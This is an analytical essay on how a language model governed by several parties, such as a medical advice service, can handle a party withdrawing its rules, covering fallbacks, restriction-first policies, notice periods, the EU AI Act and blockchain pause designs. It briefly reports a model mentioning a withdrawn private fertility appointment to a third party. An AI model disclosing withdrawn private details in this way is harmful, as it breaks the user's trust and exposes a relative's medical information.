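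Such a test should cover subjects that the departing party's rules never mentioned. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models write a program that reassembles network messages from fragments, following seven written security rules. They then deleted one rule and had the models write the program again. Across nine kinds of attack, the success rate rose from 2% to 6% without the rule about overlapping fragments, and to 5% without the rule about the first fragment. Deleting the overlap rule also doubled the number of successful attacks that the first-fragment rule was supposed to stop, from 3 in 42 to 6 in 39.

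Adding a rule had a much narrower effect. In a different program, one new requirement cut the attack it addressed from 100% to 34% and left a comparison attack at 24%. Li and colleagues can't explain the difference, and the results for deletion aren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The models were also writing programs from the rules rather than following them in conversation. This evidence is weak, but testing a few unrelated subjects takes little effort.

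Asking the model which protections it would keep doesn't reliably predict what it will do. In the same study, 13 of 14 models named a certain defence when asked what a program of that type needed, but none of the 42 programs they wrote included it. A single run isn't enough either, because relying on one would have meant misjudging about one outcome in eight for that type of program.

Exits are easiest to check when the model is small. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, wrote a published rule into a small neural network and reserved separate units in it for each party's exceptions. Removing one party's exceptions restores the network exactly, and changes no decision about subjects that those exceptions didn't cover. In one version, an exhaustive check of all 33 million valid inputs found no disagreement between the network and its rules. But if two parties have set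 limits for the same subject, the stricter limit applies, so one party's exit can still change the outcome for the other.

Nobody can list every question a patient might ask, so a language model can't have this guarantee. O'Hare also concedes that when the network contains only the published rule, an ordinary table of exceptions produces the same decisions. For the medical model, that is an argument for moving any rule that fits in a table out of the language model.

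### Filling the gap that a party leaves

Fallback rules work best when they are simple and predictable. If the hospital group leaves, for example, the model might refer every question about doses to a pharmacist until the parties agree on something better. But the choice of fallback also affects bargaining long before anyone leaves. If the fallback stops all discussion of doses, the hospital group's threat to leave is more powerful, because every patient would be worse off. If the model would instead switch to a drug list from the regulator, the threat is much weaker. The parties should therefore expect to argue about fallback rules as hard as they argue about the main ones.

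A frozen copy avoids that argument by keeping the departed party's own words, as Britain did with EU law. It works better for bans than for lists of facts. "Do not send records to insurers" means much the same after two years, but a drug list that nobody has updated for two years is dangerous. Frozen facts should therefore expire early, and one of the remaining parties must be willing to answer for any ban that stays in force.

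Leases on copies of a rulebook limit how long an exit takes to reach every copy. The parties could also put their consent on a lease, so that each party's rules lapse unless it renews them. No party would then stay a member through inertia, but the period should not be too short, because a party that misses a renewal date leaves by accident. If twelve parties renew once a year and each has a 2% chance of missing the date, an accidental exit happens about once in four years. If they renew monthly with the same chance of missing each date, there would be nearly three a year. A reminder and a few days' grace would prevent most of these.

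Giving the model only the net rules reduces relapse and can also keep a withdrawn item private. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) describes a user who asked for a schedule to share with someone called Sam, added a relative's fertility appointment, and then withdrew it. GLM-5.2 left the appointment off the schedule but told Sam that it would "leave the Maya IVF retrieval out". GPT-5.5 didn't name the item. When the user excluded the appointment from the start, neither model mentioned it.

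The drawback is that a model that was never given the old rules can't explain why it now refuses questions it used to answer. The service should tell patients about the change, using a notice outside the conversation.

Letting unaffected work continue requires deciding which work is unaffected. OpenZeppelin, which publishes components for blockchain programs, documents a pause that stops new operations from starting but lets committed work continue. This is easy to enforce, but it lets a job finish even if the reason for the pause applies to it. An agent that checks its authority only at the start of a job has a similar weakness. Santos-Grueiro argues that the service carrying out the action therefore has to check the agent's authority again when it acts.

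### Restricting first and reviewing later

The parties can also treat exits differently according to their effect. Under a restriction-first policy, a party's demand to stop or limit something takes effect at once, while the removal of a safeguard waits until somebody has reviewed the consequences. The usual reason is that a mistaken restriction is often easier to undo than the mistaken removal of a safeguard. For example, the parties can correct a model that wrongly refuses to discuss a blood test, but they can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to an insurer.

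A transistor in O'Hare's paper shows why even a clean withdrawal may need a review. A European standard for spacecraft lets engineers use such parts at up to 80% of their rated voltage, which is 72 volts for this one. In radiation tests of one batch, under the mildest conditions tested, the parts survived up to 65 volts and failed a little above that. Suppose a firm had contributed a 65-volt limit to the shared network and then withdrew its consent and left. The network would go back to accepting 72 volts, as the design intends, even though the transistor would still fail at that voltage.

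American rules on labels for biological medicines, such as vaccines, work similarly. Under eCFR's *Changes to an approved application*, a manufacturer may add or strengthen a warning as soon as it submits the change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must wait for approval before making most other changes to the text. The fast route also covers deleting a false or unsupported claim about what the product does, so it depends on whether a change makes the product safer to use, regardless of whether the change adds or removes words.

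The parties to a model need to sort withdrawals by the same test. This is not always as easy as telling a permission from a ban. If a party withdraws a duty to tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, the model will say less, but the change removes a safeguard and should not take effect immediately.

FDA (2008) limited the fast route for label changes to those based on newly acquired information, and it required sufficient evidence that the product causes the harm before a warning could be added this way. New information can include a new analysis of old data. A similar requirement for new information would stop one of the parties governing a model from imposing the same restriction every month based on a complaint that the others had already considered.

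Some blockchain lending systems give the power to impose a restriction and the power to lift it to different people. At Euler, holders of one role can make part of the system read-only, and holders of another can lift the pause after a false alarm. Centrifuge's *Guardian* describes a 48-hour delay on any expansion of a program's privileges, so that the community has time to notice and react. For the medical model, any party might be able to demand a restriction, while lifting a safeguard would need a reviewer other than the party that asked for it.

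### When stopping does the harm

Restriction-first assumes that stopping is fairly safe. In medical advice it often isn't, because many of the serious errors language models make there are omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needs. Someone who can't find out whether two painkillers are safe together may take both.

In the earlier calculation about doubtful messages, a 2% chance of danger was enough to justify stopping only because carrying on could do 50 times as much harm as a needless pause. If the two harms are equal, stopping is justified only when danger is more likely than not, so the case for an automatic stop no longer holds. If stopping does twice as much harm as carrying on, the threshold rises to 67%.

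The lending system Compound faced this problem when the price of a token that borrowers used as security collapsed. According to The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets*, the token had fallen to $0.86 while the system still valued it at $1.06, so borrowers could take out more than their security was worth. A precautionary pause protected the system by stopping new loans, but it partly harmed users, who couldn't withdraw their own money until a governance vote had settled new risk limits. In an earlier review of Compound's code, OpenZeppelin (2019) had described an emergency power designed to leave users free to withdraw and repay.

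The same distinction suggests a better policy for the medical model. The parties could list a few things that no single party may stop, such as directing people to emergency care, warning about overdoses and telling patients how to reach a doctor. If a party restricts anything else, the model should give the next safest answer instead. For example, if the regulator suspects the model is giving wrong doses, the model can stop quoting doses and send patients to a pharmacist, but still explain what the medicine is for.

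Stop signals raise a similar problem. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) proposes a standard line of text that a server can use to turn an automated agent away or halt it mid-task. If the agent can't read the signal, it must treat it as a refusal. That is sensible for an agent about to alter a company's database, but a patient describing an overdose should not lose help because of a garbled message.

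### When one party can block the rest

An immediate right to restrict can also turn into a veto. The European Union's AI Act deals with this by letting one national authority act first and having the others review its decision afterwards. Under *Article 79* (European Commission), an authority that finds an AI system in breach gives the operator at most 15 working days to correct the problem. If the operator doesn't, the authority can restrict the system in its own country without waiting for the other member states. The restriction counts as justified if nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days if the breach involves a practice the Act bans.

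If somebody objects, the European Commission's *Article 81* gives the Commission six months from the original notification to decide, or 60 days for a banned practice. If the measure was justified, every member state must then restrict the system. If it was not, the first state must withdraw it. This suits a group of parties because the one that imposes a restriction doesn't decide whether it was justified. But a mistaken restriction could last for half a year, which is too long for a service that patients use every day. A restriction under Article 81 also begins in only one country, whereas a restriction on a shared model normally affects everyone. Where possible, a party's emergency restriction should therefore start with its own patients or members.

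Under the AI Act, a restriction counts as confirmed if nobody objects. The parties to a model could instead let an emergency restriction expire unless somebody confirms it. The signal in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* can include an expiry time. Expiry alone protects a small group much better than a large one. If each party may impose two restrictions a year of up to 14 days each, three parties could restrict the model for 84 days a year and twelve for 336. If a restriction ended after 3 days unless a second party supported it, twelve parties each acting alone could restrict the model for at most 72 days.

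That second party should give its reasons openly. In a pilot of O'Hare's system, parties could veto each other's proposals based on their own private records. One party made nine proposals, watched the votes, and estimated another's secret limit at 37, when it was actually 38. O'Hare dropped the vetoes and gave the decision to a neutral body with its own test cases, although no such set of cases exists yet for any real application. A hospital group that blocked proposals because of confidential incident reports could reveal their contents in the same way.

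### When exits come often

A notice period that works well for one exit may not work for a dozen. Suppose each party withdraws on average once in two years, independently of the others, and either returns soon or makes way for a replacement. Twelve parties then produce six withdrawals a year. The chance of getting through t years without one is

P = e^(−6t)

which is about 23% for 90 days.

| Parties | Withdrawals per year | Chance of 90 days without one |
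|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 69% |
| 12 | 6 | 23% |
| 50 | 25 | 0.2% |

Although each of the twelve parties looks quite dependable on its own, users will usually see at least one withdraw within three months. Requiring long notice doesn't solve this. With 90 days' notice, at least one party would be in the process of leaving 77% of the time, compared with 26% for 18 days' notice, so the operators would rarely have a settled set of rules to test.

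These figures rest on assumptions that could fail. If departing parties never came back and nobody replaced them, the twelve would shrink to about seven after one year and four after two, and exits would become rarer because fewer parties remained. If a shared grievance made parties leave in pairs, there would be three disruptions a year and the chance of 90 days without one would rise to 48%, but each disruption would be larger. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of its members that leave. The parties might therefore agree to renegotiate the whole arrangement if, say, a third of them give notice within a month.

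The rate of one exit in two years is only an illustration, and far higher than the rate at which states leave treaties. Counting exits also overstates their effect on most users when those exits affect only a narrow subject.

Fixed exit dates would help more than longer notice. If withdrawals took effect only on the first day of each month, users would know which twelve days a year the rules might change, and the operators could test several exits together. Under the notice model, a party that decided to leave on a random day would wait an average of 15 days. The total cost would average 34, slightly more than the 28 for an 18-day notice period but far less than the 60 for leaving at once. Urgent restrictions would still take effect immediately.

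### The case for leaving at once

The analysis so far treats a prompt exit as a disruption to manage, and some people would reject that starting point. If the hospital group has withdrawn its consent and the AI model keeps quoting the group's drug list for another 18 days, it is using the list without permission. The notice model counts this as a harm of h a day, as though a large enough benefit to others could always justify it. In medicine, a patient who tells a doctor to stop expects the doctor to stop as soon as it is safe, even if the patient signed a consent form that morning. Stopping safely may take a surgeon the few minutes needed to close a wound, but that doesn't justify a delay of weeks.

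One reply is that the hospital group also consented to the notice period. Tenants and employees routinely accept such terms, and few people think a month's notice makes a tenancy involuntary. This reply is good if the group knew what it was joining and could have refused the terms. It is much weaker if the provider has since changed the model, because the group never agreed to serve out its notice under a system that behaves differently. Any party should therefore be free to leave immediately after a material change to the model or to the other parties' rules.

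Under the common law, the effects of consent can also outlast the consent itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revoking an AI agent's authority ends its actual authority at once, but the person or company behind it can remain bound to outsiders who deal with the agent in good faith and haven't heard about the revocation. Entering the revocation in a register may not count as notice unless legislation provides that it does. A hospital group that left the medical model at noon could still have to honour an order that a laboratory, unaware of the exit, accepted at one o'clock. This protects the laboratory without forcing the group to remain a member, and it gives the group a strong reason to announce its exit widely.

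Restriction-first addresses much of the objection from consent. When the hospital group withdraws, its permissions end immediately, so the model stops using them in the group's name. Only bans, such as the association's, stay in force for a few more weeks. This requires nothing of the association, and the operators can remove its name the same day.

The remaining danger is that a notice period keeps a bad rule in force. The association may be leaving because its ban has turned out to harm people, for example by stopping the model from warning a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs. Suppose each day of the ban does 5 units of harm to patients, on top of the 1 unit that waiting does to the association. With a total daily harm of 6, τ = 10 and d = 60, the best notice period falls from 18 days to zero. But the parties would first have to agree that the ban was harmful, and if they could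 do that, they might have amended it and kept the association as a member.

A long notice period can also take up most of the time before a decision to leave is reversed. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, could not do so until November 2020, and rejoined 107 days after leaving. Supporters of the agreement can count the delay as a success, but to a voter who had wanted to leave, it looks like a rule that stayed in force after an election that should have ended it.

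Long obligations do not always discourage exit. In *Strategized Exit*, Wu (2024) studied 473 investment treaties and argues that a long period of continued protection for existing investors can benefit a host country whose reputation has improved, contrary to the purpose of the clause. One possible reason is that existing investors have less cause to pull out when their protection continues, so the government loses less by exiting the treaty.

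For the medical model, the review of a withdrawn ban needs its own deadline. The regulator and the hospital group might have 18 days to test the model without the association's ban and decide whether either wants to adopt the ban. If neither does, the ban ends on the nineteenth day, and patients hear about this beforehand, while they can still decide what to tell the model.
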